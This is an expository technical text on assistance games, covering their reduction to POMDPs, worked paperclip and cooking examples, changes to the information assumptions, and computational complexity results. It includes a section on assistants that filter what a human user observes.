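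### The robot's belief is enough

An optimal POMDP policy can be based on only the current belief about the hidden state. Here s is visible, so the belief consists of s and a distribution b over θ. The robot and the coordinator have the same information, so b is also the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude, in a corollary to the theorem, that there is an optimal joint policy in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief, and the human's action depends on those and θ.

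After the human takes action aᴴ under prescription δ, Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ) = b(θ) × 1[δ(θ) = aᴴ] / Σ_φ b(φ) × 1[δ(φ) = aᴴ],

where φ runs over all the values in Θ, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. The transition probability T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) has dropped out. It does not depend on θ, so it appears in every term and cancels. Once the robot has seen the human's action, it learns nothing more about θ from the next state.

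Because b is a sufficient statistic, the players lose nothing by behaving the same way after two histories that end in the same state with the same belief. For example, the coordinator could tell the human to add meat whichever recipe she wants and tell the robot to add bread, or it could swap the two ingredients. Both histories end with one bread and one meat on the counter and even odds on the recipe.

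The corollary holds for the optimal pair, but not for every human a robot might meet. For example, if a human always copied the ingredient the robot last added, the robot would need to remember that ingredient to predict her next move, and the counter and the belief may not contain it.

The update uses the whole prescription δ, so each player still has to know the other's policy. The human knows θ, but she also has to track b because her next prescription depends on it. To do this, she needs to know the prior P₀ as well as the joint policy. The NeurIPS reviewer found it strange to assume that both players know the distribution over θ, and suggested treating it as the robot's own prior belief. Under that reading, the human still needs to know the robot's prior.

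With the belief included in the state, the planner faces an ordinary MDP in which nothing is hidden. For an endless game its optimal value satisfies

V(s, b) = max_{δ, aᴿ} Σ_θ b(θ) { R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, δ(θ), aᴿ) V(s′, b′) },

where b′ is the belief after the robot sees the action δ(θ). With a fixed horizon, V also depends on the number of steps left.

*Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (2017) uses the same construction for a human whose attitude to risk is private. The coordinator does not know her risk parameter, so it chooses a strategy for each possible value to minimise the machine's measure of risk. The paper proves that the solution is an equilibrium of the two-player game. As before, adding the belief to the state makes the problem fully observable.

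### Only finitely many beliefs can occur

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not mention a further consequence of the reduction, but a short argument establishes it when Θ is finite. A POMDP always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, so the coordinator can use prescriptions that assign exactly one action to each θ. The human's action then has probability 1 under some values of θ and probability 0 under the rest. The update deletes the values with probability 0 and rescales the others, which keep the relative odds they had in the prior. However long the game lasts, the belief is just the prior restricted to the set B of values that have survived:

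b(θ) = P₀(θ) / P₀(B) if θ is in B, and 0 otherwise,

where P₀ is the prior given the starting state. A set of |Θ| values has 2^|Θ| − 1 non-empty subsets, so no more than that many beliefs can occur for a given prior. The cooking game has three: even odds, certainty of a sandwich and certainty of soup. With ten reward parameters there are at most 1,023.

The belief also changes at most |Θ| − 1 times in a game, since each change permanently removes at least one value. Because S is finite, the fully observable version of the problem has at most |S| × (2^|Θ| − 1) reachable states, whereas in most POMDPs an agent with unreliable observations can reach infinitely many beliefs. The bound is still exponential in |Θ|, so it is useful only when there are few reward parameters.

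The argument fails if the human is noisy. The human who chose at random between meat and bread led the robot to a belief of 3/5, which is not among the three beliefs above. A Boltzmann-rational human chooses better actions more often but takes every action with some positive probability whatever θ is, so her actions shift the odds without ruling out any value of θ. If each of her actions favours a sandwich by 3 to 2, the robot's belief goes from 1/2 to 3/5, 9/13, 27/35 and so on without ever repeating.

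Deletion also makes the optimal robot vulnerable to human error. If the human makes one mistake in following a deterministic prescription, the robot may delete the true θ, and no later action can restore it. If her mistake is an action that the prescription doesn't assign to any surviving value of θ, the denominator in Bayes' rule is 0 and the robot's belief is undefined.

### Paperclips and staples

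Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate assistance games with a human and a robot who make office supplies. The value of p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, so a high θ means the human prefers paperclips. The human goes first and makes two items. Her options, written as (paperclips, staples), are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The robot sees what she made and then chooses (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0). Under the standard rules both players act in every round, so the game ignores the robot's action in the first round and the human's in the second.

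In the original game, θ can be any number from 0 to 1. A version without discounting, in which θ is 0.2, 0.48 or 0.8 with equal probability, is small enough to solve by hand. In the first round, the coordinator chooses from 3³ = 27 prescriptions for the human. In the second round, it chooses only the robot's action.

The solution starts from the last step. The reward is linear in θ, so the robot's expected reward depends only on the mean m of its belief. Making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − m), making 50 of each is worth 50, and making 90 paperclips is worth 90m. The robot should therefore make only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and both if m is in between. With three values of θ, only seven beliefs can occur:

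| Values of θ still possible | Mean | Robot's best action | Expected reward from the robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | (0, 90) | 72 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | (50, 50) | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | (90, 0) | 72 |
| 0.2 or 0.48 | 0.34 | (0, 90) | 59.4 |
| 0.48 or 0.8 | 0.64 | (90, 0) | 57.6 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.5 | (50, 50) | 50 |
| all three | 0.493 | (50, 50) | 50 |

In the first round, the coordinator weighs the value of the human's two items against what the robot will learn from them. The 27 prescriptions fall into five groups according to which values of θ the robot can tell apart afterwards. Within a group, the robot's items are worth the same on average, so the best prescriptions are those that maximize the value of the human's items. The next table shows a best prescription from each group, with the human's actions listed in the order θ = 0.2, 0.48, 0.8.

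| What the robot can tell apart | Prescriptions | A best one | Human's items | Robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three values | 6 | (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) | 1.40 | 64.67 | 66.07 |
| 0.8 from the other two | 6 | (0, 2), (0, 2), (2, 0) | 1.41 | 63.60 | 65.01 |
| 0.2 from the other two | 6 | (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 0) | 1.39 | 62.40 | 63.79 |
| 0.48 from the other two | 6 | (1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1) | 1.01 | 50.00 | 51.01 |
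| nothing | 3 | (0, 2), (0, 2), (0, 2) | 1.01 | 50.00 | 51.01 |

The best joint policy has a value of about 66.07. Under this policy, the human makes two staples if θ is 0.2, one of each if θ is 0.48, and two paperclips if θ is 0.8, and the robot makes more of whatever she made.

A human who acted as if she were alone would follow the prescription in the second row. At θ = 0.48 she slightly prefers staples, so she would make two staples, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot then could not tell 0.48 from 0.2 and would make 90 staples, worth 46.8 to her. If she signals by making one of each, she gives up 0.04, but what the robot makes is worth 50 to her, which is 3.2 more. The α-vectors, with one entry for each θ, are (73.6, 51, 73.6) for signaling and (73.6, 47.84, 73.6) for acting as if alone, so signaling does at least as well for every θ.

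Information is so valuable here that even signalling with the wrong item would be better than acting alone. Suppose the human made two paperclips when she wanted staples and two staples when she wanted paperclips, and the robot knew this. Her own items would be worth only 0.60 on average, but the pair would still earn 65.27. They would earn 66.08 if the robot knew θ from the start, so under the best joint policy, the robot's initial ignorance of θ reduces their earnings very little.

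The best code also depends on the prior. If 0.48 were more than 15 times as likely as 0.2, the human should make two staples when θ is 0.48 and one of each when θ is 0.2. This swap gains 0.04 when θ is 0.48 and loses 0.6 when θ is 0.2. A robot that saw two staples would then know that θ was 0.48 and would make 50 of each.

In the original game, θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a human acting alone makes one paperclip and one staple only if θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that in the optimal equilibrium she does so whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and 0.554). With the robot's response included, her options are 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. The 92 staples are worth 92(1 − θ), which falls below 51, the value of making 51 of each, when θ passes 41/92. The pair earns 69.27 on average, compared with 69 if she chooses as she would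 alone. The researchers use this game to prove that when a robot expects expert demonstrations, a human's best response may be to give it something else.

### Who agrees on the joint policy?

All of these calculations assume that both players follow the pair the planner has chosen. The paperclip game has only one optimal pair, but other games have several. In the two-step cooking game, the robot can start with bread while the human adds meat if she wants a sandwich or tomatoes if she wants soup. If she adds meat, they need one more unit of bread. In one optimal pair the robot adds it and she adds nothing, and in another the roles are reversed. If the players follow different pairs, they end up with either three units of bread or one, and the sandwich fails in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that having several optimal pairs creates a coordination problem, and leave it to future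 work.

Players can also settle on a pair of policies that is not optimal. Suppose that the human in the three-value paperclip game acts as if she were alone, and that the robot would respond to one paperclip and one staple by making 90 staples. She never makes one of each, so this response does not lower the robot's reward. At θ = 0.48 she would earn 47.8 by making one of each, slightly less than the 47.84 she gets now. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so they stay at 65.01.

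Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction assumes someone can program both players to follow a set policy, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that optimal pairs might still help to train people to be better teachers. They consider it important to research further how two independent players come to adopt policies that are best responses to each other.

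Malik and colleagues simulated some mismatches in the cooking game. When both players followed the optimal pair of policies, they always made the right dish. When the robot was designed for an optimal partner but the human acted as if she were alone, they succeeded 74% of the time. A robot designed for a human who acts alone did no better, at 70%, so most of the loss came from her failure to signal. The robot's model of the human mattered more when she also made random mistakes. The robot designed for an optimal partner then succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 48% for a robot with the right model of her.

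The same researchers ran a very preliminary study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one programmed to interpret their actions as teaching and the other to interpret them as those of a person acting alone. The first robot did significantly better with five possible recipes, but not with fewer. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots, and one said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people naturally signal which recipe they want. But the experimenters had told the participants which robot was programmed to be taught, and most participants had a technical background.

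Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider tasks in which each player can independently work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions. The robot then learns the goal after a single step, without prior agreement. The three-value paperclip game has an obvious match, since a human who wants staples can make staples. The two cooks have no comparable way to decide who should add the last unit of bread.

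## What happens when the information assumptions fail

The reduction assumes that both players see the state and each other's actions, that both know the prior, that θ is the human's only private information, and that θ never changes. Dropping some of these assumptions makes the problem only slightly harder, but the coordinator's problem becomes unmanageable when a player keeps receiving observations that the other player can neither see nor infer.

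### A reward parameter that changes

Suppose the human can change her mind, so that between steps θ moves to a new value θ′ with a known probability P(θ′ | θ), and only she sees the result. Her private history now grows with every step, but if the robot acts only on what both players see, the public history and her current θ contain everything that matters for future rewards. Nayyar and colleagues describe a more general team in which everyone sees a global state and all past actions, and each player also has a private local state that changes over time. The players lose nothing by forgetting their earlier local states. In an assistance game, the global state is s and the human's local state is θ.

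The coordinator's hidden state is therefore still (s, θ), and a prescription still assigns one action to each θ. The belief update gains one step. After the human's action has changed the belief to b′, the coordinator moves the probabilities forward:

b″(θ′) = Σ_θ P(θ′ | θ) b′(θ)

The number of possible beliefs is no longer finite, even if the human never acts at random. Suppose she switches between wanting a sandwich and wanting soup with probability 0.1 per step. If the robot starts out certain that she wants a sandwich and her actions reveal nothing more, the probability it gives to a sandwich falls to 0.9, then 0.82, then 0.756, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. However, the robot can now recover from some mistakes. If it wrongly rules out soup, it will give soup a probability of 0.1 again after the next step, whereas with a fixed θ it could never recover.

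### Players with different priors

If the players start from different priors, each may compute a different optimal joint policy. In the three-value paperclip game, a human who thinks 0.48 is 20 times as likely as 0.2 should make two staples when θ is 0.48 and one of each item when θ is 0.2. A robot that starts from equal odds expects the opposite code, so when θ is 0.2, it will make 50 of each item instead of 90 staples, and the pair will earn 51 instead of 73.6.

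The reduction can be repaired if the players agree on why their beliefs might differ. Suppose the robot has seen one of k possible pieces of evidence about the human's tastes, and both players know how likely each piece is for each θ. The coordinator can add the evidence to the hidden state, which then has |S| × |Θ| × k values, and give the robot a prescription that maps evidence to actions. With k = 2 in the cooking game, the robot has 4² = 16 prescriptions instead of 4 actions, so the coordinator has 256 choices instead of 64. The problem is larger but doesn't keep growing. But if the players simply disagree, they have no single expected reward to maximise, and the coordinator has no belief to start from.

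### Actions that the other player cannot see

The human doesn't need to see the robot's actions. She can calculate them, because under the coordinator's plan they depend only on the states and her own past actions.

Perhaps surprisingly, the reduction also survives if the robot cannot see the human's actions at all. The coordinator then observes only the next state. The transition probability no longer cancels out of Bayes' rule, because the next state is now the only evidence of what she did:

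b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) T(s′ | s, δ(θ), aᴿ)

The human and the robot may get less reward because the robot learns less, but the hidden state stays the same size. In the cooking game their reward would not drop, since the robot can tell what the human added by looking at the counter.

Noisy observation of the human's actions is harder to handle than no observation. Suppose the human points at a picture of the dish she wants, and the robot's camera misreads the gesture one time in five, but she cannot see the reading. If she wants a sandwich and the robot starts at even odds, its belief in a sandwich becomes 0.8 after a correct reading and 0.2 after a wrong one. If she points twice, its belief will be 16/17 with probability 0.64, 1/2 with probability 0.32, and 1/17 with probability 0.04. She doesn't know which belief the robot holds, so she cannot follow a policy such as "point again if the robot is still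 unsure". In the optimal policy pair that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the human's action depends on the robot's belief, which she cannot compute here.

The coordinator now has to include the robot's readings in the hidden state and prescribe an action for every possible sequence of readings, of which there are 2ⁿ after n gestures. But if the robot displays each reading before the human acts again, the readings become common information, and the hidden state is again just (s, θ).

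### A world that only the human sees

If the robot sees the human's actions but not the state of the world, the human's private information is the pair (s, θ). She can ignore the pair's past values for the same reason she could ignore those of a changing θ, so the coordinator still has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. However, a prescription must now assign an action to every such pair. With four actions, two recipes and ten possible states of the counter, there are 4²⁰ prescriptions, or about 1.1 trillion, compared with 16 when the robot can see the counter.

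*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies learning in a repeated game where the human observes a latent state and the assistant observes only her actions. The benchmark is the total reward over T steps of the best joint policy in hindsight. The paper's algorithms run in polynomial time and achieve a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of this benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per step tends to zero. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

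### Private observations on both sides

In a partially observable assistance game, neither player necessarily sees the state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* defines it by adding three things to the usual tuple: a set of observations Ωᴴ for the human, a set Ωᴿ for the robot, and the probability

O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ)

that they receive the observations oᴴ and oᴿ after both have acted and the world has moved to s′. Each player chooses its next action using its own past observations and actions. The rest of the game is unchanged.

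These games are computationally equivalent to two-player Dec-POMDPs, which Bernstein and colleagues proved are NEXP-hard in the worst case. As the paper notes, the games are therefore NEXP-hard too.

The coordinator can still be defined, but its hidden state now consists of s, θ and both players' private histories. If the robot has four actions and makes one of two private observations at each step, it has 4² = 16 possible prescriptions after one observation, 256 after two, 65,536 after three and about 4.3 billion after four. The human's prescriptions must specify an action for every combination of θ and her history, so their number grows even faster. Nayyar and colleagues' result that a single unchanging rule is optimal in an endless game no longer applies, because the set of private histories keeps growing. A designer could stop the growth by letting each player remember only its last few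 observations, but this might exclude the best policies.

### An assistant that hides information

Private observations also change what good assistance looks like. In one example from *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, a user wants to install CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics processors, and asks for a list of versions. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. Only the assistant knows which ones work. It can remove any versions from the list before she sees it, but it can't communicate with her in any other way. She then picks a version to install, and both players earn 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

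The optimal assistant removes every incompatible version. If two of six available versions work, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a third of the time. With the filtered list she always succeeds, even if she doesn't know the assistant has changed it.

The paper defines an action as observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give the human a strictly more informative observation. "More informative" means that she could produce the worse observation from the better one without knowing the state. By this definition the assistant interferes when it filters the list, because anyone with the full list could cross out entries. But a user who knows the assistant's policy can learn from the filtered list which versions work, which she could not learn from the full list. The paper proves that if interference is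 judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of by single actions, there is always an optimal joint policy without interference. There is also always an optimal joint policy without interfering actions if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the human unlimited messages without losing reward. In practice, reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them.

Hiding things is riskier when the human has private information too. The paper tests this with a game in which she chooses one of five products. Each product is worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them, here two. The assistant hides the products with the lowest second numbers, counting the ones it can't see as 0.5, and she chooses from the rest. The average reward is easy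 to calculate for two extreme kinds of human:

| Products hidden | Human picks at random | Human picks the highest first number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.052 | 1.352 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.292 |
| 4 | 1.208 | 1.208 |

If the human picks at random, the assistant should hide all but one product, making the choice for her. If she always picks the product with the best first number she can see, it should hide only one, since hiding more would make too little use of what she knows. The paper's simulations of Boltzmann-rational humans show the same trade-off between these extremes, and they show that the assistant gains more from hiding products when it has more private information.

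### When sharing information makes planning easier

In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, Liu and Zhang (2023) study how much easier planning becomes when players share only part of what they know. Their first algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it chooses prescriptions for every possible value of the common information.

The algorithm relies on the assumption that beliefs are strategy-independent. Given the common information, the probabilities of the state and the private information must be the same whatever policies the players have been following. Liu and Zhang prove that it then runs in time

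max_h C_h × poly(|S|, A, P_h, H, 1/ε),

where H is the number of steps, C_h is the number of possible contents of the common information at step h, P_h is the number of possible combinations of private information, and A is the number of joint actions. For a team, the result is a joint policy that neither player can improve by more than ε on their own, which need not be close to the best one.

The formula looks harmless, but C_h and P_h cannot both be small. If each player remembers all its own observations and actions, then every joint observation and action so far must be stored somewhere, either in the common information or in the private information. With O possible joint observations, this means that

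C_h × P_h ≥ (OA)^(h−1).

Sharing information only moves it from the players' private histories to their common history. With four joint observations and four joint actions, the number of possible private histories times the number of possible common histories is already at least 16⁹, or about 69 billion, at the tenth step. Naive planning therefore takes time exponential in the horizon, however much the players share.

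To avoid this, Liu and Zhang share information and then discard the older part of it. This is safe if the observations are informative enough. They require a number κ > 0 such that any two beliefs b and b̃ about the state satisfy

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb̃‖₁ ≥ κ ‖b − b̃‖₁,

where O is now the matrix of observation probabilities. In other words, beliefs that differ must predict observations that differ at least κ times as much. A sensor that reports the true state with probability κ and a random state otherwise meets this condition. Errors in an old belief then fade exponentially, on average, as new observations arrive. The planner can start from a uniform belief L steps ago and use only what the players have shared since then, with L proportional to κ⁻⁴ log(|S|H/ε).

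When players share everything after a one-step delay, for example, the common information has at most (OA)^L possible contents. The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning its exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This is a huge improvement for long horizons, but the exponent also contains κ⁻⁴, so the running time grows quickly as sensors get worse. κ⁻⁴ is 16 when κ is 0.5 and 10,000 when κ is 0.1. Liu and Zhang also show that the result requires both information sharing and informative observations. With only one of them, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

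Finding the best joint policy is harder still, because the planner must choose both players' prescriptions together at each step. Liu and Zhang prove that this step is NP-hard even for two players, but tractable if one player's private information includes the other's.

An assistance game has this nested structure, but its beliefs are not strategy-independent, because what the robot infers from each action depends on the human's policy. Keeping only recent steps could also lose information the robot needs, because a human who signals her recipe once, at the start, may never signal it again. Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, drop the assumption of strategy-independence for two opponents, one of whom sees everything. Their method still works backwards, using prescriptions and beliefs based on common information, but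 they give no comparable bound on its running time.

Liu and Zhang prove that a quasi-polynomial algorithm can find a joint policy within ε of the best for an assistance game in which the human receives a new θ at every step and the robot learns each value one step late. For example, a cook might take a new order at every step and pin up the slip for the robot one step later. The robot's belief about the current order then depends on the earlier orders, not on how the cook behaves. The result still holds if the players see the kitchen through noisy sensors, provided that the human sees the robot's readings immediately, the robot receives the human's readings one step later, and the combined readings are informative enough.

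## How hard assistance games are to solve

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim that the reduction makes assistance games under the standard rules exponentially easier to solve than general Dec-POMDPs. This isn't obviously true, because the coordinator has few hidden states, which makes the problem easier, but an enormous number of actions, which makes it harder. Complexity theory provides a way to check which effect is larger.

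### Complexity classes and planning problems

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions. In planning, the question is whether some policy earns an expected reward of at least K. They ask how much time or memory an algorithm needs in the worst case, as the description of the problem gets longer. Four classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
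- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Memory is reusable, so such an algorithm can explore an exponentially large tree of possibilities by storing only the branch it is on.
- NEXP is like NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long and the algorithm has exponential time to check it.

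Each class contains the ones before it. Most researchers believe all four are different, but proofs exist only for some pairs, including P and NEXP. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that ordinary MDPs are P-complete and finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, even with two agents, so solving them probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

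Their proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the problem is to decide whether an n × n grid can be filled with square tiles of given types while obeying rules about which types may sit next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a game for two agents. Each agent sees one randomly chosen square of the grid and names a type of tile for it. They lose a point if their answers break a rule, for example if they saw the same square but named different types. Neither agent knows which square the other saw, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid.

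The environment reveals the squares one binary digit at a time, so a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 squares takes only 40 steps to set up. But each agent's policy has to specify a tile for each of 1,048,576 squares. A short game can therefore require an exponentially long policy.

A puzzle cannot be encoded this way in an assistance game. The robot has no private information, and the game's description lists every value of θ the human might have. A prescription has one entry for each θ, so it is never much longer than the description.

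Other restrictions on a team can reduce the difficulty. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem becomes NP-complete if the agents together see the whole state and each agent's transitions and observations are independent of the others'. The problem remains NEXP-complete if the only restriction is that the team has a goal state to reach.

### The coordinator's actions

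The coordinator chooses one action for the robot and one human action for each possible θ, which gives |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| combinations. The table shows how this number grows when each player has three actions and the world has 1,000 states. A two-step plan specifies what to do now and what to do after each of the human's three possible actions, assuming the robot can predict the rest of the next state.

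| Values of θ | Hidden states | Prescriptions for the human | Coordinator's actions | Two-step plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 9 | 27 | 531,441 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 243 | 729 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 10,000 | 59,049 | 177,147 | 9.8 × 10²⁰ |

Increasing the number of θ values from two to ten multiplies the number of hidden states by 5 and the number of actions by 6,561. Malik and colleagues conclude that exact POMDP algorithms can use the reduction only on very small games, and they then remove the human's prescriptions from the set of actions.

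In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) classifies the coordinator's reduction as exact because it preserves the values of policies and therefore the solutions. He adds that exact reductions have drawbacks, and distinguishes reductions that make a problem tractable from those that "merely relabel the difficulty".

The reduction to a POMDP does not by itself show how hard assistance games are to solve. POMDPs are in PSPACE, which means they can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of a description that lists every action. For an assistance game, that description is exponentially long in |Θ|, so the algorithm may need exponential memory, which is enough to solve any problem in NEXP. This argument alone therefore does not show that the reduction makes the problem easier.

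### A search that needs little memory

A planner can avoid writing the POMDP down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not give the following argument, but it supports their claim.

Since an optimal coordinator never needs to randomise, the robot's belief is always the prior restricted to the set B of values of θ that have survived so far. Let W_t(s, B) be the best reward the players can still collect with t steps left, with each θ in B weighted by its prior probability. It satisfies

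W_t(s, B) = max_{δ, aᴿ} { Σ_{θ in B} P₀(θ) R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_{aᴴ, s′} T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) W_{t−1}(s′, B_{aᴴ}) },

where B_{aᴴ} contains the values in B for which the prescription δ chooses aᴴ. When no steps are left, W is 0.

The planner computes this by depth-first search. It tries one prescription and one robot action, follows each possible outcome to the end of the game, saves the total, and reuses the same memory for the next combination. It stores one record for each step on the current branch: the state, the surviving set, the prescription and robot action being tried, and the totals so far. Each record has about as many entries as θ has values. With ten values and a game of 20 steps, the planner keeps 20 short records, even though it may try 177,147 combinations at every point in the search.

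The search may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory, so finite-horizon assistance games are in PSPACE. This argument assumes that the number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of the game's description, as it is when the horizon is written in unary, with one mark per step. In binary, 21 digits can specify a horizon of over a million steps, for which the search would need over a million records. Bernstein and colleagues similarly require the horizon to be shorter than the number of states.

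The same search would fail on the tiling game. When the agents name their tiles, each has seen 20 binary digits that the other hasn't, so a prescription has over a million entries, and each further digit doubles that number. Assistance games are easier because their prescriptions stay short.

The 2016 claim therefore holds as a comparison of worst cases. Known algorithms need exponential time for assistance games and doubly exponential time for general Dec-POMDPs. However, this gap is unproven because nobody has shown that PSPACE and NEXP are different.

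### Assistance games are as hard as POMDPs

Assistance games could still be easier than other problems in PSPACE. The hardness of general POMDPs doesn't rule this out, because in the POMDPs that come from assistance games, the hidden part of the state, θ, never changes and doesn't affect transitions.

Bernstein and colleagues turn any POMDP into an equally hard two-agent problem by adding a second agent that sees everything but has only one available action. An assistance game with an idle human looks similar but is easier to solve, because the robot can never learn anything about θ. It can only maximise the reward averaged over the prior, which is an ordinary MDP problem solvable in polynomial time.

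The problem becomes hard again once the human has two actions. An example is a game with a row of switches that start unset. The robot sets some switches and coin tosses set the others, one at a time in a fixed order. The human's θ is a list of switch positions, such as "switch 1 up or switch 2 up", and any one of them satisfies her. After each switch is set, she can wait or stop the game. Both players earn 1 if she stops it when the latest switch matches an item on her list, and nothing otherwise. The state records only the latest switch and its position, so the description of the game stays short.

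Suppose the two possible lists are "1 up or 2 up" and "1 down or 2 down". If the coin sets switch 1 and the robot then sets switch 2, the robot can satisfy both lists by putting its switch in the opposite position, so the players always earn 1. If the robot has to go first, it satisfies one list, and the coin has a 1/2 chance of satisfying the other. The players then earn 3/4 on average if the lists are equally likely.

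The human cannot help by signalling, because the only signal she can send ends the game. The players can therefore earn 1 on average only if the robot has a strategy that satisfies every possible list, however the coin lands. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is the same as deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, the standard example of a PSPACE-complete problem. Finite-horizon assistance games are therefore PSPACE-complete, like finite-horizon POMDPs.

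This result applies to games where the number of reward parameters can grow. If |Θ| is fixed, the numbers of prescriptions and surviving sets are polynomial in the rest of the description, so a planner can work backwards through all of them in polynomial time. For example, a cooking game with two recipes is easy in theory even if the kitchen is large.

### Games without a last step

POMDPs that go on forever are much harder to solve. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy earns more than a given amount. This is true with or without discounting.

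With discounting, a planner can still get close to the best value. If γ is 0.9 and no reward is larger than 1 in size, everything after the first 100 steps is worth less than 0.0003, so the planner can ignore it. But it can't always decide whether the best value is above a threshold, because the gap between the two may be smaller than its current error bound.

The undecidability result does not apply to discounted assistance games. Because only finitely many beliefs can occur, each game is equivalent to a finite MDP, which linear programming can solve exactly. The computation may take exponential time, but it always finishes.

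The size of this MDP better indicates the work involved than the number of coordinator's actions does. Once the robot has ruled out some values of θ, the planner can ignore the actions prescribed for them. The number of distinct prescriptions, summed over every nonempty set of remaining values, is (|Aᴴ| + 1)^|Θ| − 1. With 1,000 world states and three actions each for the human and the robot, the MDP has 45,000 combinations of state, belief and action for two values of θ, about 3.1 million for five, and about 3.1 billion for ten. The computation for ten values would be large but possible. Twenty values would give 3.3 × 10¹⁵ combinations.

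This method fails if the human makes random mistakes or θ can change, because infinitely many beliefs may then be possible.

### Settling for a good policy

Approximate planning, which may be all anyone needs, is also hard for general POMDPs, as Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) explain in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. They give a faster algorithm for POMDPs in which a decoder can identify the hidden state from the latest observation alone with probability at least ρ, whichever state it is.

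This helps little with assistance games. The coordinator might tell the human to do the same thing for every θ, so her action would reveal nothing about θ. No decoder could do better than guess, and ρ would be at most 1/|Θ|. The exponent in the algorithm's running time is proportional to 1/ρ, so it grows in proportion to the number of reward parameters. The base also includes the number of actions, which is exponentially large for the coordinator.

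Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show exactly how good an efficient approximation can be in a one-round assistance game. The human sees θ and chooses one of M_H actions. The assistant sees her action and responds with one of its own M_A actions. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on θ and both actions. If θ has N possible values, there are

M_H^N × M_A^(M_H)

pairs of policies, because the human needs an action for every θ and the assistant needs a response to every human action. With ten values of θ and three actions each, that is 59,049 × 27, or about 1.6 million pairs.

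This game fits the standard rules if it takes two steps, with the robot's action ignored in the first and the human's in the second. The delay makes the game difficult to solve. In a standard one-step game, the players act simultaneously, so the robot can't respond to a signal, and for each robot action the planner can pick the human's best action for each θ separately.

### Why signalling resembles a covering problem

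Suppose the human wants one of six dishes, all equally likely, and can press one of two buttons. The robot then brings one of three trays. Tray A has the ingredients for dishes 1, 2 and 3, tray B for dishes 4, 5 and 6, and tray C for dishes 2, 3, 4 and 5. The players earn 1 if the tray has the ingredients for her dish, and the button she presses affects the reward only through the robot's choice of tray.

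With six dishes and two buttons, some dishes have to share a button. The best policy uses one button for tray A and the other for tray B, and always succeeds. A planner that started with the most useful tray would pick C and could then add only one more dish with its second choice, so it would succeed five times out of six.

The players' success rate depends only on how many dishes the two chosen trays cover together. Finding the best policy is therefore an example of maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. With two buttons and three trays, the possible choices are easy to check by hand, but with 20 buttons and 100 trays there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 different trays.

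Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that any maximum coverage problem can take this form. The elements become values of θ, the sets become the assistant's actions, and k becomes the number of human actions. For any choice of sets, the human can signal the first one that contains her θ. Conversely, for any assistant policy, the fraction of elements covered by the sets it uses is at least the reward it earns. If the assistant randomises, we can use Bayes' rule to quickly find a deterministic response that earns at least as much.

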